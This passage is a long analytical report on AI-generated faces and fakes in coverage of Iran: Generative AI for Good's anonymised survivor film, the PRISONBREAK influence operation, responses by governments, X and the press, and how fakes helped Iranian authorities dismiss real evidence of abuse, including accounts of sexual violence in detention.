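The best-documented film about Iran presents a woman under the pseudonym Maral. Generative AI for Good released it on 9 March 2026 with Iran House, an organisation that supports survivors of political violence. The fullest account of the film is *‘I Am Not Afraid’*, an article in Kayhan Life, a news site for Iranians abroad. The accusation on X refers to "victims" in the plural, and there may be other Iranian films, but published descriptions of the project identify only this one.

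Maral said that security forces arrested her during the crackdown of January 2026 and drove her away in a van. They took detainees into a room in groups of seven or eight. She expected a beating there, but she said that men raped the women in groups and that the assaults went on for a week. She recalled the attackers saying, "You are war booty." She attempted suicide twice after her release.

The organisers disclosed that AI had created the face and said they had kept Maral's real voice. Kayhan Life does not say whether the film itself carries a notice about this. The Druze girl's film includes a notice that AI is protecting her identity. The accusation on X came with a short clip, which can easily omit a notice that appears only at the beginning of a film.

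Keeping Maral's real voice makes the film more authentic but less safe for her. Relatives, former cellmates and guards could recognise it, and a security service could compare it with recordings of former detainees. Kayhan Life does not report whether she is still in Iran or whether the film-makers altered her voice slightly. If they left it unaltered, the AI face protects her much less than it seems to.

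Her description of the attackers also needs checking. She said they spoke Arabic and included Afghans and Iranians, and that she later came to believe they belonged to the Fatemiyoun, a militia that Iran's Revolutionary Guards recruited from Afghan Shia to fight in Syria. Arabic is not those fighters' native language. Some may have learned it in Syria, the group may have included men from another militia, or Maral may have misidentified them. A mistake about the militia would not mean she invented the assault. But the presence of foreign fighters is a politically important claim, and her later belief is weak evidence for it.

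### Why the group uses AI faces

Mlamdovsky Somech told The JC that stigma, shame and fear of punishment stop people from telling their stories. At the conference in April, Sawsan Kheir, a researcher at the University of Haifa, said that it is almost impossible to talk about sexual violence in a very conservative society. In Iran a survivor also has to fear the state, because the men she accuses may work for the authorities that could arrest her again.

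Some Iranian survivors can speak openly because they have left Iran. DuCharme's *Voices of Iranian Women and Other Reflections from CSW70* describes a session where Iranian women living in the United States and Canada spoke, including one who had been shot in the eye at a protest in 2022. The session took place in New York in March 2026, during the UN's annual meeting on women's rights, to which the release of Maral's film was linked. DuCharme does not mention the film. If the public heard only from exiles who can show their faces, it would learn little about women who stayed in Iran or have close family there.

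There is therefore a good case for anonymous testimony, but the case for using an AI face is less clear. Mlamdovsky Somech said that her group had no other safe way to let the women speak. However, Amnesty International has published Iranian survivors' accounts in writing, using only first names, in a report with an abstract artwork on its cover. A silhouette or an actor would also hide a woman's face just as well.

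People may respond more strongly to an AI face that seems to look at them than to a dark outline. Mlamdovsky Somech has been open about wanting this effect, telling The Jerusalem Post that AI could help by "creating empathy and trust". Empathy is a reasonable aim for a film about rape, but a realistic face can also make people trust an account without giving them any more reason to believe it.

The testimony could still be genuine, since a real woman may well have said every word in a film that shows an artificial face. Alimardani and Rigot want people to stop assuming that "AI equals fake", because AI editing now appears in real photographs, and they defend anonymity for people who document violence.

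### The critics' case

Quds News Network's *Exposed*, an article from a Palestinian outlet that campaigns against Israel, sets out the accusations at length. It promises to introduce readers to the Israelis behind the testimonies of "entirely imagined women" but does not show that any of the women is imaginary. It argues instead that nobody can independently check the testimonies, a much weaker claim that is fair on the public evidence. It also concedes that the group may have had nothing to do with the collage of eight women prisoners that Donald Trump shared that month. The women in the collage were real, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*.

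Quds also quotes the founder misleadingly. It puts her question "What if history could be rewritten at the touch of a button?" beside a line from George Orwell, as if she wanted to rewrite history. In an English article for CTech, which may be a version of the piece Quds quotes, she says that AI disinformation threatens Israel and the memory of the Holocaust, and in that context her question reads as a warning.

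Mlamdovsky Somech does, however, see AI as a tool in a contest over opinion. In *Generative AI called up for duty*, written during the Gaza war, she described a "war over people's consciousness and narratives" in which "we all become soldiers and fighters". CTech reported in 2025 that her organisation had been working to amplify "the Jewish and Israeli narrative" since the Hamas attack. Viewers therefore have reason to look carefully at which survivors the group chooses to present.

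According to Kayhan Life, the project covers Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Israel, Rwanda and Iran. Rwanda and Ukraine have little to do with Israel's conflicts. Most of the Middle Eastern cases involve accusations against Israel's enemies, and the list does not include Gaza or the West Bank. Even true stories can support a one-sided argument if they are chosen selectively.

The critics also object that the films helped make the case for war. Maral's film came out nine days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, when an account of rape by Iranian forces could make the bombing seem more justified. But the UN women's rights meeting, held every March, was an obvious reason to release it then, and the film concerned a crackdown from before the war. The statements in Kayhan Life call for accountability and healing, and do not mention military action. There seems to be no published evidence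 that the film changed anyone's view of the war or that officials used it to defend the attack. The film was convenient for supporters of the war, but that does not show that the group made it for them.

### The ties to Israeli state bodies

Material from the group itself confirms that it has worked with an Israeli ministry. The Jerusalem Post produced its article on "Hack the Hate", a Tel Aviv conference about online antisemitism, jointly with Generative AI for Good and the 8200 Alumni Association. The article lists the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism among the conference's partners. In it, the head of the association recalls meeting Mlamdovsky Somech on a trip to New York that the ministry helped to organise.

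Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, and the association is a network of its veterans. Working with the association is different from working with the unit, but Quds doesn't clearly distinguish the two when it refers to "networks directly associated with Unit 8200".

The ministry also has a slight connection to the testimony project. *AI vs. Antisemitism*, Generative AI for Good's invitation to an evening event in New York, lists the ministry as a collaborator and includes a ten-minute presentation of Hearing Their Voices by the founder. The invitation gives the date as Holocaust Remembrance Day, without a year. Israel marked the day on 14 April in 2026, which fits the X user's remark on 21 April that the group had held a conference in New York "last week".

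Public bodies also helped sponsor the earlier campaign about domestic violence. Neither the article nor the invitation suggests that the ministry paid for, commissioned or approved Maral's film, and UNITAR's list of co-sponsors for the Geneva launch contains no Israeli ministry. The evidence supports calling the group a partner of the Israeli state on antisemitism, but it doesn't show that the government produced the group's Iranian testimony.

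### What others have documented in Iranian custody

Evidence independent of the AI films shows that Iranian security forces rape detainees. Amnesty International (2023) documented rape and other sexual violence by intelligence and security forces during the "Woman, Life, Freedom" uprising that began in 2022. The survivors included women, men and children as young as 12.

Amnesty International's *Iran security forces used rape and other sexual violence* gives some of their accounts. A man called Farzad said that plainclothes agents gave him electric shocks, beat him and gang-raped him in a police special forces van. A woman called Maryam described being gang-raped in a Revolutionary Guards detention centre by attackers who mocked her for wanting liberation.

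A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached similar conclusions. It found rape and torture, which may amount to crimes against humanity, according to *Voices of Iran* by Justice Rapid Response, an organisation that supplies experts to international investigations.

The evidence for January 2026 has been checked less thoroughly. Local sources told Iran International that soldiers on duty at a detention facility had raped two girls, aged 15 and 17, after their arrest at protests on 8 January. Other sources described the rape of a young woman and another 17-year-old at an unofficial detention site that the two believed belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. The sources said some victims had attempted suicide. Iran International opposes the Iranian government and relies here on unnamed sources, so these reports carry less weight than Amnesty's investigation.

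Maral's account resembles these cases in details such as the van, the group assaults and the political or religious taunts. The resemblance makes the account plausible, but it is weak evidence that the film is genuine, because anyone inventing a testimony could have read Amnesty's report first. If the film turned out to be invented, Amnesty's findings would be no less reliable.

### How to tell protected testimony from invention

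Viewers could rely on a film like Maral's if it had clear labels, proper consent and independent verification. The film-makers largely control the first two, but someone else has to do the verification.

| Safeguard | What it should cover | What is public about Maral's film |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Which parts are AI, who translated the words, where and when any added footage was shot | The organisers disclosed the AI face and said the voice is real |
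| Consent | The artificial face, the editing, political uses of the film, the survivor's right to withdraw | A general assurance about the whole project |
| Verification | The witness's identity, the original recording, the translation and the main facts | No known statement from an outside investigator |

Mlamdovsky Somech accepts the need for labels. She told CTech that audiences should know "what is fake, what is not". A label that stays on screen throughout would be best, since it would still appear in any short clips people share.

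SIMA Studios' *Hearing Their Voices* (2026), a page announcing an award for the project, states that the film-makers collected all the testimonies "ethically and with informed consent", but does not explain how anyone checked this. The page also includes a summary of a different film, about a police boot camp for girls from a Copenhagen housing estate, so nobody seems to have edited it carefully.

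Proper consent requires more than a signature. The Murad Code, an international code of conduct, sets minimum standards for people who gather or use information about sexual violence in conflict. Its companion guide, *In Our Own Words*, which is based on survivors' views, warns that the way people do this work affects whether survivors feel exploited and whether they regret sharing their stories. A survivor who agrees to an AI film needs to know that strangers may call her a fake, that politicians may use her account to argue for a war, and that she cannot withdraw a clip once others have copied it. A 14-year-old would find these risks especially hard to judge.

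Generative AI for Good's *AI for Justice and Safety*, the programme of an event it helped to organise in New York in March 2026, lists consent, control, anonymity and long-term safety as core principles. These are sensible, but they all concern the survivor's interests, and a viewer could not use them to determine whether the testimony is true.

These accounts are hard to verify independently because the details that would let the public check them, such as the date of an arrest, the prison and the names of cellmates, would also let the Iranian authorities identify the witness. The usual solution is to give those details in confidence to an investigator, who can interview the witness, look for medical or detention records and compare the translation with the original recording. The investigator can then publish a short statement of what they could and could not confirm.

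Iran House may already know some of this. Its founder, Azadeh Afsahi, is a psychotherapist who works with former political prisoners, according to Oslo Freedom Forum's *Azadeh Afsahi*. She may have met Maral. But Iran House helped to release the film, so its confirmation would not be independent.

Prominent partners are no substitute for examining the testimonies either. Ynet's *Responsible AI takes center stage at Tel Aviv summit* reports that in the first half of 2026, the EU's delegation to Israel, the Cypriot embassy and Microsoft Israel held an event in Tel Aviv with Generative AI for Good, where Mlamdovsky Somech presented the project. The partners evidently trusted the group, but the article does not suggest that any of them had examined a testimony.

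A body that investigates all sides of the conflict would be a better candidate. A UN Human Rights Council paper on Iran, for example, covers both Israel's bombing of Evin and the arrests, prosecutions and killings at checkpoints that followed in Iran. If investigators like these stated that Maral exists and that the film reports her words accurately, critics of Israel would find it hard to dismiss the statement.

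The film-makers could also preserve the original recording so that investigators can check it later. Alimardani and Rigot recommend tools such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses record and encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it. The film-makers could deposit the encrypted file with an archive and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the recording. The code would reveal nothing about Maral. If she later chose to testify in court, the code would show that nobody had changed the recording since the film came out, but the court would still have to decide whether to believe her.

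## How governments, the platform, Iranians abroad and the press responded

Israel has neither admitted nor denied running PRISONBREAK, and no other government seems to have acted on Citizen Lab's findings. The longest replies came from Iranians abroad, who argued mostly about the separate campaign for Reza Pahlavi.

### Israel

CyberScoop asked the Israeli embassy in Washington for comment in October 2025 and got no immediate response. The prime minister's office, the army and the foreign ministry seem to have made no public statement about the network. Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, had not retracted his post of the fake gate video when Citizen Lab published its report, more than three months after major news organisations had deleted the footage. He may well have believed the video when he posted it, but fact-checkers had since given him good reason to take it down. Leaving it up is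 poor evidence that he knew who made it, because a retraction would have embarrassed him whether or not he knew.

The closest thing to an acknowledgement is O.'s May 2026 interview with Ilnai about the Mossad's influence branch. A source who knew the branch's fictitious accounts well told Ilnai, smiling, that "every politician would want a poison machine like this". Neither O. nor the source connected those accounts to PRISONBREAK, but the interview would make it hard for Israel to claim that it doesn't use such methods against Iran.

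Ilnai also asked O. whether the branch could turn its tools on friendly countries or on Israelis. O. had heard that worry before and called it "not a tangible danger", because the staff would have to start again for any country other than Iran and Lebanon. Five months later, Haaretz reported that accounts that had promoted Pahlavi were helping Netanyahu's election campaign. Nobody has tied those accounts to the Mossad, but if Haaretz is right, somebody redirected Persian-language accounts to target Israelis without much difficulty.

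In Israel, Haaretz and TheMarker published their own investigation of the Pahlavi campaign, and Ynet summarised Citizen Lab's findings, calling the campaign "alleged" in its headline. Ynet's article included no government comment. It reported that the researchers called the operation "relatively small" for a country with Israel's capabilities and suggested that an Iranian opposition group or Iranian intelligence might have run it.

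These doubts are reasonable, but Fittarelli and colleagues do not raise them in their published report. Ynet may have taken the remark from an interview, but it says the researchers "wrote" it.

### Iran

No named Iranian official seems to have commented on the PRISONBREAK report. Iran's state-run press did use it. On 6 October 2025 Iran Daily, an English-language newspaper published by the state news agency, reprinted CyberScoop's article under the original reporter's name. The text of *Israeli cabinet likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (Johnson, 2025) differs from the version on CyberScoop's site in several places:

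| Subject | CyberScoop | Iran Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Evin Prison | Holds political prisoners and dissidents; rights groups have tracked mistreatment, torture and executions | Holds political prisoners |
| @KarNiloufar's second Evin video | AI imagery combined with real footage of repression in Iran | AI imagery |
| Iranians Israel killed | Nuclear scientists | Scientists |
| Suspected operator | Israeli government | Israeli cabinet |
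| Customers of Team Jorge and Archimedes Group | Government clients | Cabinet clients |

An editor in Tehran probably cut the missing lines, since both of the longer omissions concern Iran's treatment of its own citizens, but CyberScoop could have added those lines after Iran Daily copied the article. The change to the video matters most, because it would have led readers of Iran Daily to think the whole video was fake.

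"Cabinet clients" looks like the result of an automatic search and replace, since the two firms worked for customers around the world. The editors needed to make only a few cuts for an accurate article about an Israeli operation to suit the Iranian government. They kept the word "likely" in the headline and, surprisingly for a state newspaper, the description of Evin as a jail for "thousands of political prisoners".

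News outlets also covered the findings in Persian. A list compiled by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC) includes BBC Persian, Radio Farda, Euronews and Nour News, an outlet close to Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

State television returned to the theme in June 2026, when Press TV's *Israeli firm linked to digital interference campaigns across several countries* (2026) covered a French agency's findings about an Israeli company active in Europe, Africa and the United States. The story was unrelated to PRISONBREAK, but it allowed an Iranian broadcaster to cite a Western government against Israel. In March 2026, PolitiFact had reported that Iran was also using fake accounts and releasing AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels.

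### Reza Pahlavi's circle

After the protests of January 2026, Pahlavi's communications director responded to Haaretz in an opinion article for The Jerusalem Post. The article mainly attacks the reporting that Israel had considered Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as a future leader of Iran, but also the "so-called 'investigation'" of the Pahlavi campaign. It does not mention PRISONBREAK or Citizen Lab.

According to the director, Haaretz had dismissed Pahlavi's support as "merely an artificial network of Israeli-funded bots". The director countered that millions of Iranians filled the streets on 8 and 9 January after Pahlavi called on them to.

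This rebuts a stronger claim than the newspapers needed to make, because Pahlavi can have many real supporters and still benefit from fake ones. The crowds are evidence of genuine discontent, but people had already been protesting over the economy and may have come out for reasons other than Pahlavi's appeal. Ilnai's Israeli source supports the director on one point, saying of the bazaar protests that started the wave in December, "We had no connection to it." The denial is fairly believable because the Mossad had good reason to claim some credit for the protests.

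The director's most serious accusation is that Iranian state television broadcast the Haaretz story and that the authorities used it as a pretext to arrest and torture activists and force them to confess to spying. The article names no prisoner and no broadcast. The accusation is still plausible, because Iran had arrested hundreds of people as Israeli spies after the June 2025 war. The Mossad told Ilnai that none of them was its agent. But the government was already making such arrests readily and did not need a newspaper article to justify them.

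Other parts of the article are less careful. It reports that "many Iranians" believe Haaretz's coverage of Israeli pilots refusing to serve in 2023 helped incite the Hamas attack of that October. It also describes growing trust in Israel among Iranians based on the director's conversations, but people willing to talk to an aide of Pahlavi are unlikely to be typical.

### Iranian Americans

NIAC, which favours diplomacy with Tehran and opposes the monarchists, treated the investigations as proof of what it had long suspected. In *Engineered Fear*, it wrote that the division and slander among Iranian Americans "was never organic" and that Israel had funded and managed it.

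The harassment it describes was real. An activist received Persian-language threats of rape and murder. Someone made a bomb threat against a University of Chicago panel with the journalist Negar Mortazavi. Darya Farivar, a Washington state legislator, received death threats just before she was sworn in.

PRISONBREAK can't explain these cases. NIAC links them to the 2022 protests, but the PRISONBREAK operators registered almost all of their accounts in 2023 and barely used them until 2025. Their posts also aimed to get Iranians to revolt, and Alberto Fittarelli and colleagues describe no attacks on activists in America. According to Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, the lead researcher, told Mortazavi on her podcast in November 2025 that the campaign "never had any traction in real life". If so, it can hardly have split a community abroad.

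NIAC's better evidence is the study it commissioned from Social Forensics. NIAC's *When Van Jones Blamed “Iranian Propaganda”* reports that the study found 1.5 million tweets attacking 23 people and organisations, and that 125,000 a day were aimed at NIAC during ten days in October 2022. At that rate, NIAC would have received 1.25 million tweets in ten days, leaving only 250,000 for the rest of the sample. The daily figure may be a peak or come from a different count.

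NIAC also refers to "hundreds of thousands of fake accounts", many of them new and with crown emojis in their profiles. But real monarchists could also have opened accounts during the protests and used crowns. NIAC's claim that official Israeli government accounts followed dozens of the fakes is stronger, though the staff who followed them may not have known they were fake.

Alex Shams, another critic of foreign support for Pahlavi, argues more broadly in *Our Man For Tehran* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United States and private backers have spent millions building up Pahlavi through Persian-language television as well as fake accounts. The targets of this effort, according to Shams, include Iranians who oppose the Islamic Republic but also reject a king or a foreign-backed coup. The Iranian government can call these people foreign agents and monarchists can call them friends of the government,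 so they have reason to resent both sides.

NIAC and Pahlavi's camp each claim to represent the majority. NIAC cites its own 2025 YouGov poll, in which most Iranian Americans favoured diplomacy, while Pahlavi's director cites the crowds in Iran. Both claims could be true, because they concern people in different countries.

### Western governments

No Western government or legislature appears to have taken action over PRISONBREAK. Fittarelli told Dawn that democratic governments "should refrain from adopting the same methods" as autocracies, but no Western official seems to have addressed the point.

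The network's audience helps explain this. Agencies that deal with foreign interference usually protect their own voters, but these posts were in Persian and aimed at the citizens of a hostile state. The United States was also an ally of Israel, the main suspect, and was itself Citizen Lab's second suspect.

The closest official action came from the French agency Viginum, which investigated the Israeli company BlackCore over France's 2026 municipal elections. France was acting to protect its own elections.

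### X

Fittarelli and colleagues sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when they published two days later. Two days is short notice, so the lack of a reply alone is weak evidence that X ignored them. The web version of the report, dated 14 October, repeats that X had not replied and adds no update. CyberScoop described the campaign as still active in the week of publication. Neither X nor the researchers seem to have announced since then whether X suspended the accounts.

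X's authenticity policies already cover the use of engagement features to "artificially impact traffic", which describes purchased reposts, so X would not have needed a new rule to act. Fittarelli and colleagues complain that many platforms have cut or closed the teams that used to remove coordinated fake accounts, though they give no figures for X.

X introduced a new rule on 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the second war. Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced that users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI will lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a further violation. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) stresses that users can still share such videos. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) points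 out that the rule applies only to people enrolled in the revenue programme.

The rule would have done little to stop PRISONBREAK. It covers posts like the fake gate video, but whoever was paying the operators presumably did not expect advertising revenue from X to cover the expense. There is no evidence that any of the 53 accounts belonged to the programme. The rule also does not cover most of the network's other material, including the forged BBC article, the recycled chanting videos, the still pictures of Khamenei and the song about water shortages.

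Enforcement depends on somebody noticing the fake. Posts can be flagged through AI metadata or Community Notes, which users write and rate, according to The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage* (2026). The metadata may not be there to check, because platforms strip information about a file's origin when users upload it, a practice Alimardani and Rigot criticise. Notes take time, as does detailed analysis. DW published its analysis of the gate video four days after @KarNiloufar posted it, when news organisations had already shown it around the world.

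X does not seem to have published how many users it has penalised. The only figure comes from a 4 March post by Bier, reproduced in The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026). He wrote that X had found a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war videos, and that the accounts had been renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February.

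That was the day before the war began, so the man might have known it was coming. He could also have guessed from the tension beforehand or, if Bier was using American time, renamed the accounts after hearing about the first strikes. It was still 27 February on the US west coast until 11:30 a.m. on the 28th in Tehran.

Some supporters of Israel discussed the rule as if only the pro-Iranian side made AI war fakes. HonestReporting (2026), a group that campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel bias in the media, welcomed the rule as a "noble step" against pro-Iranian propaganda. Its examples were indeed fake, including a video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that deceived a former French ambassador to Israel. It also discussed AI fakes from the June 2025 war, but mentioned only pro-Iranian ones and left out the Evin video, which Israel's foreign minister had posted.

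### The first wave of coverage, October 2025

Most early articles appeared within days of the report and relied on Citizen Lab's text. Schneier mainly reproduced the report's key findings for readers interested in security.

The Haaretz investigation came out at the same time and often became the main story. Dawn put the monarchy in its headline and covered Citizen Lab's work second. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded an influence campaign* described the Haaretz investigation as "supported by research" from Citizen Lab. That wording merges two separate inquiries and makes the evidence for Israeli funding of PRISONBREAK look stronger than it is, because the five insiders who spoke about money were describing the Pahlavi campaign.

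### The second wave, April 2026

The story returned to the news because of an argument about whether Iranian victims were real. In April 2026 Donald Trump asked Iran to spare eight women, sharing a screenshot from Eyal Yakoby, a 23-year-old pro-Israel activist who claimed that Iran was about to hang them. Tech Policy Press reports that the White House account amplified Trump's message within hours and that the State Department republished it in Persian. Iran's judiciary called the claim "fake news" the same day and said some of the women were free and the rest faced prison at most.

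The eight women were real, but people had some reason to distrust the source. In the same month, Yakoby posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a record of the January killings, and BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh debunked it.

On 21 April, X users asked why a set of portraits looked so alike, and another post accused Generative AI for Good of creating Iranian "victims". IBTimes UK embedded both kinds of post in an article about PRISONBREAK. The headline was about fake victims, but most of the article retold the investigations of October 2025. Fittarelli and colleagues had found invented protesters, neighbours and news reports, but none of their published examples is a fake testimony by an abuse victim.

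Quds News Network used the story of the eight women to introduce its accusations against Generative AI for Good. Al Jazeera also covered the theme, according to an aggregator's notice, OnPageNews' *How fake AI victims are being used to provide rationale* (2026). Researchers had already documented PRISONBREAK as a probable Israeli operation that used AI and fake Iranians, which made the newer accusations seem more plausible but was not evidence for them.

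### Incident databases

Two public catalogues of AI harms contain short accounts of the operation, with mistakes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1221* lists the correct time for the gate video and describes it as the earliest reported real-time use of AI content to influence events. The entry's only source is Citizen Lab's report. The database has a separate entry for the eight women, which avoids the confusion in much of the April coverage.

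The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary combines PRISONBREAK with the Pahlavi campaign. It also describes the harm as "realized and ongoing", although the researchers found little organic engagement with PRISONBREAK's posts and nobody has measured their effect on Iranians. Anyone who counts AI incidents from such entries could mistake attempted harm for actual harm.

### Common errors

| Error | Example | Correction |
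|---|---|---|
| The report dates from 2026 | An easy mistake for readers who first saw the story in April; IBTimes UK wrote that Citizen Lab "uncovers" the operation, but gave the right date further down | Citizen Lab published it on 2 October 2025 |
| The war was in June 2023 and the Evin strike on 24 June | CyberScoop, copied by Iran Daily | The war was in June 2025 and the strike on 23 June |
| The fake gate video went up at 11:52 | IBTimes UK | @kavehhhame posted text at 11:52; @KarNiloufar posted the video at 12:05 |
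| The gate video had 46,000 views | IBTimes UK | The figure belongs to @KarNiloufar's second Evin video |
| PRISONBREAK was part of the Pahlavi campaign | L'Orient Today, OECD, NIAC | Separate investigations described them, and no public evidence shows a common operator |
| Citizen Lab had "medium confidence" that Israel was involved | AI Incident Database | The phrase concerns coordination with @TelAviv_Tehran; Citizen Lab rated Israeli responsibility "high likelihood" |
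| Researchers confirmed that a state ran the operation | IBTimes UK, which called it one of the "first confirmed examples" | Citizen Lab could not attribute it conclusively |

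## How fakes have damaged real evidence of abuses in Iran

Iran Daily's article about PRISONBREAK did not mention that the network's second Evin video also contained apparently real footage of abuse.

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS and several colleagues argue that fakes made in the name of Iranians often give Iran's government grounds to dismiss genuine evidence, whoever made the fakes. In Tech Policy Press, Alimardani blames the Iranian state, opposition and exile media, and foreigners who use Iranian victims to promote a policy for the problem.

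The government's censorship makes this easier. In January 2026, contacts in Shiraz sent Alimardani photographs that showed only blood on the pavement, because the photographers could not risk raising their phones. AI videos of the protests were much more dramatic. By 14 January the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven, from both supporters and opponents of the government, with about 3.5 million views in total, according to Chopra (2026).

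### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that the existence of deepfakes gives anyone caught on a real recording. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war-crimes trials. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order could say that the audio was cloned. The claim could help the defence even if the judges did not believe it, presumably because prosecutors would have to spend time answering it.

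Governments denied evidence long before they could blame AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". Iran's government would deny abuses even if nobody had ever made a deepfake. The main question in the cases below is therefore whether fakes made its denials easier to believe.

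### The eight women in Trump's collage

Donald Trump posted Eyal Yakoby's collage of eight women on 21 April 2026, hours before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Islamabad. Yakoby had claimed that Iran was about to hang the women.

*Trump Truth Social Post Does NOT Show '8 AI-Generated Women' Facing Execution* (Payne, 2026) includes a list of the women's cases from Iran Human Rights, a group based in Oslo. *What do we know about the viral claims of Iranian protesters* (Paternoster, 2026) compares that group's information with that of Human Rights Activists in Iran, which is based in the US. *Who Are the Eight Iranian Women Trump Referenced Regarding Their Death Sentences?* (Rezaei, 2026) adds reporting from IranWire's own sources. The table shows what these sources knew in late April.

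| Woman | Reported situation | What was uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bita Hemmati | Under a death sentence from a Tehran court | Whether the Supreme Court would confirm it |
| Mahboubeh Shabani | In prison in Mashhad, accused of helping wounded protesters | Iran Human Rights reported capital charges; the US group could not confirm how serious they were |
| Diana Taherabadi | A girl of 15 or 16 in juvenile detention, threatened with a death sentence | Whether a trial had begun |
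| Ghazal Ghalandari | Arrested in Yasuj | Her age (16 in some reports, over 18 according to IranWire's source) and whether she was still in custody |
| Venus Hosseininejad | A Baha'i woman who confessed on state television under pressure; out on bail | IranWire could not confirm her release |
| Golnaz Naraghi | An emergency doctor; out on bail | IranWire could not confirm her release |
| Panah Movahedi | Missing since a protest on 9 January | Whether she was alive |
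| Ensieh Nejati | Arrested in Darab on 10 January | IranWire could not confirm the arrest; the US group's sources said she was still in custody |

The women were real, but Yakoby's claim was badly wrong. Rights groups knew of only one death sentence, and the defendant could still appeal.

In its "fake news" reply, which The Times of Israel quotes, Iran's judiciary said that the women still facing charges would get prison at most. This was wrong, since Iran Human Rights already knew about Hemmati's death sentence on 22 April. The judiciary's claim that none of the women had a "final" death sentence was more accurate. Rezaei explains that a death sentence becomes final only when the Supreme Court confirms it.

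Iran Human Rights' *Four January Protesters Including Woman Sentenced to Death* (2026) reports that the court convicted Hemmati of "operational action" on behalf of the United States, which carries a mandatory death sentence under a 2025 espionage law. The court blamed her for injuring a member of the Basij militia. In January, state media had broadcast what the group calls a forced confession, made in the presence of the head of the judiciary.

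Trump announced on 22 April that Iran would free four of the women immediately and jail the other four for a month. No court or rights group had reported this. HRANA's *Mahboubeh Shabani Remains Detained Without Charge Resolution in Mashhad Prison* (2026) found Shabani still in custody 160 days after her arrest, which would be around 12 July. She too faced a charge of "operational action", in her case in support of Israel and the United States.

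The judiciary did not dispute that the women existed, and Rezaei writes that it acknowledged having held all eight. If so, officials knew something about Movahedi that her family had been unable to find out. But Iran's embassy in South Africa wrote on X, "Hurray, Trump saved 8 AI-generated people", according to TRT World. It then posted its own grid of eight AI-generated women in hijab, joking that they faced execution the next day and adding "Thanks to chatgpt".

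The photographs in Trump's collage had black backgrounds and unnaturally smooth skin, which Alimardani takes as signs of AI enhancement. The embassy's pictures, by contrast, showed people who did not exist. The fact-checking site Snopes could not tell whether anyone had used AI or ordinary editing software on the collage. The retouching made the embassy's joke possible, but the judiciary's reply would have been just as effective if the photographs had been untouched, because the judiciary was answering a false claim about executions.

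Trump claimed a diplomatic success, and Iran corrected him. Alimardani argued that the women's cases had become harder to defend, but it is hard to tell whether this was true for Hemmati. A month later the Supreme Court overturned her death sentence and her husband's and ordered a retrial, according to *Iran's Supreme Court overturns death sentences of Bita Hemmati* (2026) by Hengaw, a Kurdish rights group. Hengaw gives no reason for the decision, so Trump's post may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

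### Fake pictures of the January killings

Yakoby had posted the AI-generated picture of a blood-soaked Tehran street on 9 April, and BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh exposed it within hours. The Persian on the shop signs was nonsense and the bodies were anatomically wrong. Yakoby deleted the post, but copies of what appears to be the same picture spread on X, Instagram and Threads. Siwei Lyu, a forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, judged it "likely AI-generated" in Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*.

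The picture showed something that had really happened. But the woman who told Alimardani about Tehran's cleaning crews had no photographs of them, because security forces were everywhere. By April, HRANA had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths in the crackdown and was investigating another 11,744 cases.

Alimardani and Rigot write that the fake picture gave the government what it needed to cast doubt on all evidence of the killings. This is plausible, but they quote no official who mentioned the picture.

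After fact-checkers exposed a fake image of hundreds of bodies piled up in Tehran's Kahrizak morgue, supporters of the government used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026). France 24 authenticated several videos from Kahrizak, some filmed in the courtyard where the real photograph was taken.

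The fact-checking site Factnameh found a way to estimate the number of bodies without relying on anonymous footage. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) explains that Tehran's forensic service gives each body a serial number, and that some of these numbers were visible in a report on Iranian state television. A body from 7 January, before the crackdown, had the number 11,607. One from 9 January had 12,166, so the service had registered at least 559 more bodies. A social media video also dated 9 January showed the number 12,554, which would raise the total to 947. Some of these people will have died of other causes, so neither figure is a count of dead protesters. But the government could hardly dismiss the lower figure as an AI fabrication, because it came from state television.

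Fakes also reached professional newsrooms. DW found an AI-generated picture of a gunman in a photo agency's material, captioned as showing Iranian security forces firing on demonstrators on 8 January. The gunman's feet were different sizes and shapes. An editor who distrusts anonymous X accounts might well trust a picture from an agency.

### The prison-transfer video

In early 2026 Iran International, the opposition broadcaster, shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed political prisoners on their way to a Revolutionary Guards base to serve as human shields. According to Alimardani, the judiciary issued a formal statement exposing the fake, then used the video to dismiss evidence about prisons in general as enemy psychological warfare. Iran International quietly removed the video.

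This case fits the argument best because an official body used a specific fake to reject genuine evidence. That evidence included accounts of how guards had treated prisoners in wartime, such as those Human Rights Watch collected after the Evin strike. The incident damaged Iran International's credibility and gave the judiciary an example it could cite again. But Alimardani does not quote the statement or explain how anyone established that the video was AI-generated, so the case rests on one short account.

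### The graves at Minab

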